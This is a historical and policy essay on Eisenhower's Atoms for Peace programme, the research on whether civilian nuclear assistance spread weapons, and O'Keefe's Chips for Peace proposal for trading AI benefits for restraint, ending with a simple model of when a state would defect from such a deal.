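# Atoms for Peace as a model for trading AI benefits for restraint

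## What Eisenhower offered in 1953 and what came of it

Atoms for Peace was a US programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries from the mid-1950s. President Dwight D. Eisenhower launched it with a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The United States supplied research reactors, fuel, training and technical literature to governments that promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and to let inspectors check. The speech also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and influenced the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Critics have long accused the programme of spreading the ability to make nuclear weapons.

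Several writers on AI governance, including Cullen O'Keefe in *Chips for Peace* (2024), have proposed a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence, in which states that accept limits on dangerous development would receive a share of the benefits. An agreement to share a technology's benefits in exchange for limits on its dangerous uses or development is a benefits-for-restraint bargain. Whether the nuclear experience supports one for AI depends first on what the United States gave, what it asked for in return and who checked compliance. These terms changed a great deal between 1953 and 1968.

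### Why the same materials serve reactors and bombs

Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military uses. Reactors and bombs both work by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, and both need fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 is one such material, but it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically uses uranium enriched to around 90%. The same kind of enrichment plant can produce either, and most of the work of reaching bomb grade goes into enriching natural uranium to reactor grade. Uranium enriched to 20% or above counts as highly enriched.

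Plutonium is another route. It hardly occurs in nature, but it forms in any reactor with ordinary uranium fuel, when the common isotope uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant can dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, without enrichment. People who run reactors and handle spent fuel also learn skills that a weapons programme needs.

American officials knew this from the start. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, a 1946 plan for the international control of atomic energy, described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". According to Peter Lavoy, who quotes that passage in *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* (Arms Control Association, 2003), the report concluded that no country could safely be trusted with atomic power, since even a mainly peaceful programme might yield material for bombs.

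### From the Baruch Plan to the 1953 speech

The first American proposal was to put an international authority in charge of nuclear activities everywhere. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. His plan was a version of the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme, to which he added sanctions for even minor breaches. He also wanted no state to be able to veto United Nations action against major ones, and he insisted that the United States keep its bombs, of which it then had nine, until inspections worked. The Soviet Union, which was racing to build its own bomb, saw the plan as an attempt to freeze the American lead. Its ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, refused to place any branch of the Soviet economy under foreign control and demanded that the Americans destroy their bombs first. The talks broke down. In August 1946 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act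 that made the whole American programme secret and in effect banned nuclear exports.

Secrecy did little to delay the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949. By 1953, according to Lavoy, American officials feared that Moscow would soon win a propaganda victory by offering developing countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

They also feared a surprise attack. The lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), which draw heavily on Henry Sokolski, a critic of the programme, trace the official thinking to NSC 68, a 1950 strategy paper. Its drafters assumed that the Soviet Union would attack only when it could destroy a hundred leading American cities. They expected about half of the Soviet bombs to reach their targets, so they put the danger point at 200 bombs, which they thought the Soviets would have by mid-1954. On this reasoning, anything that reduced the Soviet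 stock of fissile material would postpone the danger.

In August 1953, the month in which the Soviet Union tested a much more powerful weapon, Eisenhower thought of a way to reduce the Soviet stock of fissile material. Both powers would contribute material to an international bank. C. D. Jackson, his adviser on psychological warfare, recalled that the idea was the president's own and dated it to a memorandum that Eisenhower sent that month to Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the American nuclear programme (Jackson 1955). The United States had far more fissile material and more plants to make it, so a contribution that was minor for the United States would be a heavy loss for the Soviet Union. The historian John Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* (2006), quotes presidential aides who wanted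 to set the contribution at a figure that would be "difficult for the Soviets to match". If Moscow declined, it would appear to be withholding a gift from poor countries. Eisenhower and his staff called the plan "Baruch by the backdoor", but unlike the Baruch Plan of 1946, it did not require inspectors on Soviet soil, which had been one of Moscow's objections.

Eisenhower made the proposal public in December. In the *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) he invited the governments "principally involved" to contribute uranium and fissile material jointly to an atomic energy agency under the United Nations. The agency would store the material, protect it against seizure and allocate it to work in agriculture and medicine, with the special purpose of bringing electricity to "power-starved areas of the world". He conceded that the first contributions would be small. He considered it a great virtue that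 the plan could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection, since any attempt to set one up would stir suspicion. He also warned the Assembly that knowledge of atomic weapons would eventually reach other nations, "possibly all others". Yet he did not ask the countries receiving the material to renounce weapons or make any other pledge. The proposal instead restrained the nuclear powers, whose military stocks would shrink by whatever they contributed.

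Historians differ over how seriously to take this as arms control. Krige treats it as propaganda on several fronts and as a device to strengthen American military supremacy, and he has good evidence. Five weeks before the speech, Eisenhower had approved a policy of regarding nuclear weapons as munitions like any other. The American stockpile grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960, while the material offered for peaceful use rose from 100 kilograms to 40,000. The offer clearly did not restrain the American buildup. But limiting the Soviet stock of fissile material cannot have been Eisenhower's only reason for proposing the pool, because Strauss had told him before the speech that this would not work for long, and he went ahead anyway. Hydrogen bombs need only a fraction of the fissile material that fission bombs of similar power require, so a Soviet Union that mastered them could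 threaten American cities with a much smaller stock. Lavoy reads the pool as a simple first step, meant to build trust and draw Moscow into talks. The speech supports this reading, since Eisenhower listed a new channel for discussion among the plan's benefits.

When private talks opened in Moscow in March 1954, Soviet diplomats asked how the United States could expect to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by handing out reactors that produce plutonium. Strauss had devised a way to protect the pool itself, by diluting the material so heavily that a bomb's worth would fill a supertanker. Neither he nor Eisenhower had considered the plutonium that would build up in the recipients' own reactors. A State Department study under Robert Bowie then recommended that the new agency run multinational centres for making fuel, so that developing countries would not enrich uranium or separate plutonium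 themselves. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* calls this sound in theory but very ambitious, because the agency did not yet exist and only four countries knew how to do the work.

### The bilateral agreements

An international agency would take years to negotiate, and Eisenhower's officials did not want to wait. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's warning that the United States had been promising a great boon to humanity for over a year and would be in serious trouble if the offer proved "a dud and a bluff". Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the same meeting that the speech had transformed attitudes at the UN towards the United States, and that it would be a terrible mistake to let the Soviets catch up in peaceful nuclear technology.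 The United States therefore began dealing with friendly governments one at a time.

The Atomic Energy Act that Eisenhower signed on 30 August 1954 relaxed the secrecy rules of 1946, let private firms into the nuclear business and permitted exports. Section 123 required the United States and the recipient country to conclude an "agreement for cooperation" that set the scope and duration of the help. The recipient had to guarantee that it would maintain agreed security standards, would not use the material for atomic weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose, and would not pass the material on without permission. The president had to approve each agreement and submit it to a congressional committee before it took effect.

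Turkey signed the first of the standard research agreements in June 1955, and its clauses show what an ordinary recipient received and conceded:

- **Supply.** The Atomic Energy Commission would lease fuel for a research reactor, a small reactor that produces neutrons for experiments, medical isotopes and training. The limit was six kilograms of uranium-235 at a time, in uranium enriched to no more than 20%, which is far too little for a bomb at that enrichment.
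- **Information.** The two sides would exchange unclassified knowledge about reactor design, safety and the uses of isotopes.
- **Pledge.** Turkey would not put the material or equipment to any military use.
- **Inspection.** Turkey would keep records and let representatives of the Commission see how it was using the leased fuel. The inspectors were American, since no international body yet existed to send any.
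- **Return.** Turkey would send used fuel elements back to the Commission unaltered, so that the plutonium in them left the country.

The pledge covered only what the United States had supplied, so a government could keep every clause and still build a weapon from material it had mined or bought elsewhere. American export policy "ordinarily" required recipients to return used fuel, account for their material and eventually accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Lavoy finds that American officials did not enforce these rules very strictly and that other supplier countries set even weaker ones. Recipients also bargained. When the United States offered India a standard research reactor in May 1955, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, turned it down and asked for a power reactor without the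 main safeguards, which he called "onerous" and something of an insult. In this case, the Americans would consider a sale only with international safeguards.

Research reactors became the usual export. In June 1955 Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of one for countries that signed an agreement. Suppliers later moved to more highly enriched fuel, which allows a smaller and more powerful reactor core. Over the life of the programme, the United States exported more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries, mostly to fuel research reactors. The Soviet Union exported over 11 tons under a similar programme. Power reactors came more slowly. Strauss told the National Security Council that advanced countries such as Belgium would build theirs with their own money and American advice. Robert Cutler, who presented the policy paper, thought it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap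 atomic power to countries that lacked the technology to use it. Eisenhower was not persuaded, because he thought a country could train its staff while the plant was being built. He told the Council to stress the positive side of the programme.

The United States could provide training and information sooner and at lower cost. By February 1955, according to State Department minutes, it had sold heavy water to India, was sending interested countries 200 linear feet of declassified books, and expected about 300 foreign students on courses starting in March. A new school at the Argonne laboratory taught reactor science to foreigners. By February 1956, officials had reviewed 25,000 secret technical reports, fully declassified about a third, and opened about a quarter to industry engineers with limited clearance.

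Much of this material became public at a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955. Strauss had first suggested such a meeting for its propaganda value. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Commission's scientific advisers, wanted a real exchange of research without the politics, and the organisers made power reactors its main subject. The Americans displayed a small working reactor. Soviet and Western physicists talked fairly openly for the first time since the war, and, as Krige points out, also used the meeting to judge their rivals' progress. France went further than the other exhibitors and disclosed what it knew about extracting plutonium from spent fuel, the step that turns a civilian reactor into a possible source of bomb material.

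Lavoy counts early agreements with more than two dozen countries, and the Department of Energy refers to dozens over the whole programme. Some of the partners, such as Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan, had no nuclear programme before. *Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy*, a progress report on the 1955 export policy, shows what Washington wanted. Officials assessed their own success under headings that began with American leadership, then covered the cohesion of the "free world", progress in friendly nations and access to foreign uranium, and ended with preventing the diversion of material.

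### The agency and its early safeguards

Governments approved the IAEA's founding Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. Article II requires the agency to seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. The second duty covers only help that the agency itself provides, requests or supervises. A country that built a reactor on its own, or bought one without agency involvement, had no obligations to the inspectors under this article.

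During the negotiations, the American delegate, James Wadsworth, tried to close the plutonium gap by proposing that any state with an agency-assisted power reactor hand over its spent fuel to the IAEA for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, the talks stalled, and Washington told him to give way. The Statute kept a weaker rule, under which the agency may require states to deposit fissile material beyond what they need for peaceful work. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* offers three reasons for the retreat. Eisenhower did not want to lose the agency. He also thought economical nuclear power was probably at least a decade away, which made the problem seem distant. Finally, his administration was still thinking about Soviet stockpiles, and Dulles told Congress in 1956 that the programme's main attraction was that it would help keep Moscow from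 a devastating first strike. The lecture notes give the third reason the most weight. It would explain much of the retreat, since a few bombs' worth of plutonium missing in a developing country seemed minor to planners who were worried about hundreds of Soviet weapons.

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. A state declares what nuclear material it holds and records every movement. Inspectors visit, compare the records with what they can count and measure, and ask about any gap. The agency adopted its first general rules in 1961, for small reactors, and extended them to larger plants over the following years. Inspectors could not stop anyone from taking material, and congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 had already established that they would probably detect a diversion only after it had happened. The hearings also established that as much as 10% of fuel production could go unaccounted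 for even under strict inspection, as might about 2% of spent fuel. Across a large industry, the unaccounted-for material would be enough for many bombs.

The bank of nuclear material at the centre of Eisenhower's speech never became significant. Most countries that wanted fuel could get it directly from Washington, along with a reactor, a subsidy and political friendship, and the United States preferred an arrangement that let it choose the customers. In a report from around 1959, since published by the State Department, American officials acknowledged a concern that bilateral deals undercut the agency. They replied that most of the deals had come before the agency and had been effective, and they expected no major change. The United States was then paying half of the agency's operating budget. It also made separate terms for important partners. In talks with Euratom, the atomic energy community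 of six western European states, negotiators worked out what is described in the State Department record as a special arrangement for safeguards, though it included all the guarantees the 1954 Act required.

The agency did help in a few places where a direct deal was awkward. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reports that the programme reached three new countries in 1960. Indonesia signed a bilateral research agreement, while neutral Finland and communist Yugoslavia received help through the IAEA. According to Robert Strong's account of Eisenhower's arms control policy, the agency mostly became an inspectorate for bilateral projects, rather than owning and operating reactors in the developing world as its founders had imagined.

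### Renunciation arrives with the treaty

Neither the pool nor the bilateral agreements required a state to give up nuclear weapons. The NPT, in force since 1970, added that condition. Under Article II, every member other than the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promises not to make or acquire one. Article III obliges those members to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including what they produce themselves. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy if they keep to the ban on weapons, and commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

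Lavoy calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty "a refined, negotiated expression of Atoms for Peace", and the agency, the safeguards and the habit of attaching conditions to exports did all come from the 1950s. But Eisenhower did not offer technology to countries that forswore the bomb, as the common phrase "the Atoms for Peace bargain" suggests. He meant his pool to shrink the stocks of the two superpowers. The bilateral agreements traded particular reactors and fuel for a promise about those same reactors and fuel. Only the treaty tied access to a general renunciation of the bomb and inspection of a country's whole civilian programme. By then the United States had been exporting for more than a decade, including to some countries that would never sign. Even the treaty did not solve the physical problem that Soviet diplomats had identified in 1954, because it does not ban enriching uranium or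 separating plutonium. A member may do both as long as inspectors can account for the material.

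## Did sharing peaceful nuclear technology spread the bomb?

Critics say Atoms for Peace caused proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. Sophia Hatz and a co-author, who compare the programme with proposals for AI, make the milder claim that it sped up proliferation in some cases. Both claims are hard to assess because civilian nuclear assistance can contribute to a weapon in several ways.

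Peaceful nuclear technology can help a government get the bomb in four ways. The government can divert what a supplier gave it, by taking fuel or plutonium out of a civilian reactor for a bomb. It can assign scientists who trained abroad to weapons work. It can build reactors and chemical plants for peaceful reasons and find years later that they have shortened the route to a bomb. Finally, leaders who would never have started a weapons programme from scratch may be tempted to start one if they already have a nuclear industry, since the industry lowers the cost and employs people who may lobby for the programme. Safeguards were designed to catch diversion and do little about the other three routes, which a government can follow without breaking a promise.

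### India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran

India is the clearest case against the programme, although the main contribution was a Canadian reactor. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India the 40-megawatt research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water for it. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few, so a reactor can run on natural uranium. Such reactors are also good at making plutonium. India promised both suppliers to use their goods only for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained a right to inspect. Indian engineers then built a plant at Trombay to separate plutonium from the spent fuel, using a process that the United States had declassified. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained in the United States between 1955 and 1974.

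In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its word. Material, training and civilian facilities supplied from abroad all contributed to the test. It is harder to show that this help tempted India to seek a bomb, because India had other reasons to want one. It lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its own nuclear weapon two years later.

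The American contribution to Pakistan's bomb was mostly training. Pakistan received a small American research reactor, which started up in 1965 under IAEA safeguards, and sent scientists to the United States. One of them, Munir Ahmad Khan, studied at the Argonne school for foreign reactor scientists and took over Pakistan's atomic energy commission in 1972, the year its weapons programme began. But the uranium for the bomb came from centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken the designs from the Netherlands, where he worked for a contractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) reports that China supplied highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986, and that Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working.

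The contrast between suppliers is even sharper in Israel. The United States provided a small research reactor at Soreq, with inspections. Between 1959 and 1965, France provided a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, along with a weapon design. French laboratories trained Israeli scientists, and Israeli observers attended French weapons tests. Israel had its first weapon by 1967, made with plutonium from Dimona, though its scientists doubtless learned something at Soreq too.

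Iran's first reactor was also American. It started running in Tehran in 1967, under safeguards and on highly enriched fuel. A German firm began building a power station at Bushehr in 1975, but work had stopped by the time Iran started its weapons programme during the war with Iraq, as Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Iran got its centrifuge technology from Pakistan, through A. Q. Khan's network. The Tehran reactor contributed in two smaller ways. Around 1990 Iranian scientists irradiated uranium samples in it and secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium from them. In 2010 the government said it was enriching uranium to 20% to fuel the reactor. The IAEA estimated that by mid-2025 Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That June Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme, acting on what a report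 from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) describes as long-standing threats to use force.

None of the four countries took bomb material from an American reactor. India came closest, with American heavy water in a Canadian one.

### What the statistical studies found

Studying four countries that sought weapons cannot show how often countries received civilian nuclear help and did not seek them. Several political scientists have therefore compared all states over several decades to see whether those that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme or to finish one.

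Matthew Fuhrmann makes the broadest case against civilian help. His *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help with training and research reactors, so he concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". However, an agreement is a rough measure of help. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in a later version of Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor.

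Matthew Kroenig studied only sensitive assistance, which he defined as help with designing or building weapons, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help with enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make such material. He left out research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges. Kroenig followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and estimated the hazard of acquisition, roughly the chance that a state without the bomb gets one in a given year. With wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances held constant, sensitive assistance raised the hazard by 711%, to about eight times what it would have been without it. Among the 18 states that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%.

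Only nine states acquired weapons in that period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig removed each of the three in turn and still found an effect. With so few cases, though, the direction of the effect is much more trustworthy than its size.

Kroenig's list of suppliers consists of the Soviet Union, France, Italy, Germany, China and Pakistan. The absence of the United States is good evidence that the most dangerous transfers took place outside its programme. But India is missing from his list of recipients, because his definition treats the reactor, heavy water and training it received as ordinary help. The definition therefore leaves out the case that did most to discredit Atoms for Peace.

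Kroenig and three other scholars replied to Fuhrmann in an exchange in *International Security*, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Fuhrmann's findings suggest that the danger begins with any reactor or training course, while Kroenig's results concern the plants and designs that lead directly to a weapon. India fits Fuhrmann's account better, and Israel fits Kroenig's.

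Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, whose 2014 study Miller cites, looked instead at technical aid from the IAEA. They counted projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium exploration, fuel fabrication and reactor design, and compared them with weapons programmes from 1972 to 2000. For an average state, an increase from 0.7 to 4.1 active projects was associated with a rise in the yearly probability of having a weapons programme from 0.14% to 0.75%. States without weapons programmes took part in slightly more medical and industrial projects than states with them. When Brown and Kaplow controlled for the agency's aid, neither Fuhrmann's agreements nor Kroenig's sensitive transfers had a statistically significant effect on whether a state pursued weapons. A former IAEA inspector also told them that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources developed with the agency's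 help.

Nicholas Miller reaches a nearly opposite conclusion, partly because he instead measures whether power reactors make a state more likely to seek weapons. From 1954 to 2000, states with a power reactor in operation started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17% a year, against 0.25% for states without one. Including reactors under construction reverses the order, to 0.51% against 0.20%. That gap shrinks once he allows for wealth and industrial capacity, and none of his nine main models shows an effect that is statistically significant at the 95% level. In one of them, an energy programme multiplied the odds of seeking weapons by 1.4, while a strong industrial base multiplied them by more than seven. Among states that sought the bomb, four of the nine with energy programmes got it, as did three of the eight without.

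Miller concedes that such rare events limit what his tests can detect. The rate of 0.17% represents a single weapons programme, Argentina's, in 592 observations. His results also depend heavily on how North Korea is classified. If it counts as having had an energy programme, the success rates become 50% with an energy programme and 28.5% without one. He also leaves out research reactors because he is studying electricity programmes. Research reactors were the usual American export in the 1950s, so his findings cannot show that Atoms for Peace as a whole did not spread the bomb.

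### The selection problem

States that want a bomb also ask for civilian help, so civilian help and weapons programmes can occur together even where the help made no difference. Sweden, for example, set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly as a foundation for weapons. Suppliers also choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that they tended to help allies and the enemies of their enemies, with very little sign that concern about proliferation guided them. Countries in such rivalries often have their own reasons to want nuclear weapons.

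Kroenig tries to correct for this by matching recipients with countries that were similar in wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances but received no sensitive help. In the matched sample, the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. But matching can account only for measured differences, and no dataset records how badly a government secretly wanted the bomb. Brown and Kaplow looked at timing instead, and found some evidence that fuel-cycle aid was higher as much as three years before a weapons programme began, which suggests that it encouraged a few governments to start. They found no such lead for programmes already under way, so those governments may have sought out the aid that suited them.

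Selection can also make civilian help look safer than it is. A government that plans to cheat may avoid a power programme because reactors attract inspectors and spies. Israel, North Korea and Syria all pursued weapons largely in secret, and Miller's data count them as seeking the bomb without an energy programme. If the most determined governments avoid civilian power, comparing proliferation rates between countries with and without it will understate how much it could help those governments build a bomb.

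### What the help bought

Defenders of the programme argue that recipients gave something up. They accepted inspection, and many became dependent on foreign fuel and equipment that a supplier could withhold.

Miller tested the first claim with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 51.5% of cases where the country had no power reactor built or under construction, but in only 14.8% of cases where it had one. They were no more accurate overall when there was a reactor, because they overestimated far more often. For a government trying to stop proliferation, though, a false alarm usually does less harm than an underestimate. States that sought weapons alongside an energy programme faced American sanctions in 29% of the years in question, compared with 8.9% for those without one.

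Dependence seems to have mattered most in a few countries friendly to the United States. Swedish planners had intended their nuclear programme as a route to the bomb, but dependence on American supplies made it an obstacle. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors using enriched uranium made more financial sense than the heavy-water type they had planned. The enriched uranium would have to come from the United States and would be subject to inspections. The United States kept the price low to encourage this choice. Sweden also had American heavy water, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement.

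Taiwan and South Korea both launched weapons programmes before they began building power reactors. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials present argued for accepting American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also depended on American military protection, so the fuel supply does not fully explain their decisions, and Miller treats these as easy cases for his argument.

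The pressure failed in South Africa, India and Pakistan. South Africa used its energy programme to justify the enrichment plant that made its bomb material. Its leaders expected sanctions to continue whatever they did about weapons, because the sanctions were also aimed at apartheid. Leverage also requires a supplier that is willing to use it, and the United States waived the sanctions it had imposed on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s when other strategic interests came first.

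Far fewer states built nuclear weapons than people expected around 1960. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make a bomb had done so. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the capability by the 1970s. Nine have nuclear weapons today. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear security specialist writing in the magazine Asterisk, attributes the low number to security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and above all a norm against acquiring the bomb. He says Atoms for Peace helped accelerate the spread of the underlying capability. Much of what restrained states came after the original programme, partly in response to its failures, so the low number does not vindicate it.

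Leonard Weiss, the Senate aide who was the chief architect of the 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, went further. He argued in a 2003 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Atoms for Peace accelerated proliferation by helping some countries build more advanced arsenals than they would otherwise have had. This is compatible with much of Miller's evidence, because a programme can help India towards a bomb and also give Washington leverage over Taiwan, and an average across all countries will show little of either effect. Weiss's claim that the programme accelerated proliferation is well supported for India but weaker for Pakistan and Israel, which got the decisive technology from other suppliers.

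### How competition weakened the conditions

The United States could set strict terms only as long as buyers had no other supplier. India refused an American research reactor and then got one from Canada without inspections. By the 1970s France had agreed to supply reprocessing technology to Pakistan and Taiwan, and Germany had offered Brazil both enrichment and reprocessing technology. Miller cites studies that describe this kind of rivalry as a race to the bottom in export standards, in which each supplier loosens its conditions for fear of losing the sale.

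In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Kroenig argues that states give sensitive nuclear help mainly for strategic reasons, not just for money. Nuclear weapons in a distant country threaten a great power that might intervene there much more than a state that never could. The weaker state can even benefit from arming a rival's enemy. France and Israel shared an enemy in Egypt in the late 1950s, and China and Pakistan shared one in India. A commercial agreement on export standards would not have removed these incentives.

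After India's test, suppliers drew up a list of items that required safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common guidelines for exports. The United States blocked or tightened the terms of several sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment. From 1978 American law required customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves, and the Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. American reactor and fuel exports still require the agreements that the 1954 Act introduced, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026).

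A few agreements go further and rule out making nuclear fuel at all. The United Arab Emirates accepted this condition, now known as the "Gold Standard", in 2009, and Taiwan did so later. Richard Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* records that a senior State Department official soon distanced herself from the term because it implied that other American agreements were inadequate. The United States can't easily insist on such terms when customers can buy from other suppliers. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, Miller warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry is eroding the leverage his argument depends on.

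### Which kinds of help were dangerous

Enrichment and reprocessing technology was the most dangerous thing a supplier could share, apart from weapon designs and bomb material. Both the cases and Kroenig's data support this, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018) also places the key risk in the fuel cycle. Inspections offer less protection at these plants than at reactors, because the owner of a plant that makes civilian fuel can expel the inspectors and quickly switch to making bomb material.

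How much a reactor could help a weapons program depended on its type and the terms of supply. CIRUS was dangerous because it made plutonium well suited to bombs, ran on uranium that India could mine, and came with no inspectors. A power reactor that needs imported enriched fuel also makes plutonium, but an owner who uses it for weapons risks losing the fuel supply. Small research reactors like those at Soreq and Tehran made very little plutonium. Their fuel became a greater risk once suppliers moved to highly enriched uranium. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract bomb material from the safeguarded fuel of its French and Soviet research reactors, but the Gulf War interrupted it. The less enriched fuel that the United States had first leased to Turkey did not carry this risk.

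The effect of training foreign scientists is the hardest to judge. Training contributed to the weapons programmes in India and Pakistan, but thousands of people from countries that never sought a weapon took similar courses. Studies disagree about how much it matters. No safeguard applies to it, because a supplier can stop sending fuel but cannot take back what a visiting scientist has learned.

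## Chips for Peace and other offers of AI benefits for restraint

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's speech and much of its structure from the NPT and the IAEA. O'Keefe, a legal researcher who had worked at OpenAI, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies form a group that would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the gains from safe AI and deny advanced chips to states that refuse to join. The proposal covers only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. O'Keefe worried that future systems could help someone build a biological weapon, or that people could lose control of systems that act with little supervision.

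### The three commitments

Members would commit to regulating companies so that any frontier system developed or deployed on their territory met common safety standards. These standards would cover only global catastrophic risks. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the agreement would not cover models that lacked them. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the largest users of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models.

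Members would also commit to benefit-sharing. The states that gain most from frontier AI would have to pay for programmes that help the others, especially in the Global South. These could include subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead in deciding what would attract them. Some developing countries feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

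The remaining commitment is nonproliferation, which means members would cooperate to stop outsiders from building or obtaining high-risk systems. They would protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and control exports of chips and perhaps of cloud computing. O'Keefe thinks the group could start out much like COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls during the Cold War.

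Each commitment makes up for a weakness in the others. Benefit-sharing compensates states for the costs of regulation. Export controls keep outsiders from using laxer rules to undercut members. Export controls alone would give most of the world no reason to support the arrangement, but the shared benefits provide one.

The whole package depends on control of chips. When O'Keefe wrote, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the semiconductor supply chain's value. TSMC in Taiwan made 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML built the lithography machines needed to make them. A state that the group shut out would struggle to train a frontier model.

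O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Instead, members would negotiate standards through a central organisation and write them into their own laws. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would also review each other, as happens in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

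O'Keefe sees several obstacles. Arms control bodies are often short of money, and this one would need a large budget. The scheme also works best if private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds its own systems for national security would have to regulate itself, and others may regulate a national champion leniently. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be able to join, but he thinks the agreement would be seriously weaker without China if China builds an independent chip industry. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, already describes China as rapidly advancing its own AI chips and expanding its cloud infrastructure abroad.

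Another difficulty is that a country with no frontier developers gives up very little by promising to regulate them. It can usefully promise to refuse to host companies fleeing stricter rules, guard the chips it receives and help enforce export controls. But most of the dangerous development takes place in the United States and China, and benefits for other countries do not restrain it.

### When a state can keep the benefits and break the deal

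The benefits have to be generous enough to make membership worthwhile, but a state that leaves could take its chips or model weights with it and use them for the work the agreement was supposed to prevent. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that are "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", though he does not have a design that achieves both.

A simple model shows why the form of the benefit matters as well as its size. Suppose a state receives a benefit worth b every year, and gives each year d times as much weight as the year before, where d is less than 1. If the benefit continues indefinitely, its total value is b + bd + bd² and so on, which adds up to b / (1 − d). Let r be the share of that value the state could keep after breaking the agreement, and let g be what it would gain by breaking it. The state loses only what it cannot keep, so it complies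 if

(1 − r) × b / (1 − d) > g

If b = 10, d = 0.9 and g = 40, the benefit is worth 100 in total. When the supplier runs the model in its own data centres and can switch off access at any time, r is 0. The state would lose 100 to gain 40, so it complies. If the supplier has already handed over chips or weights that preserve 70% of the value, r is 0.7 and the state would lose only 30, so the deal fails, as it does whenever r is above 0.6.

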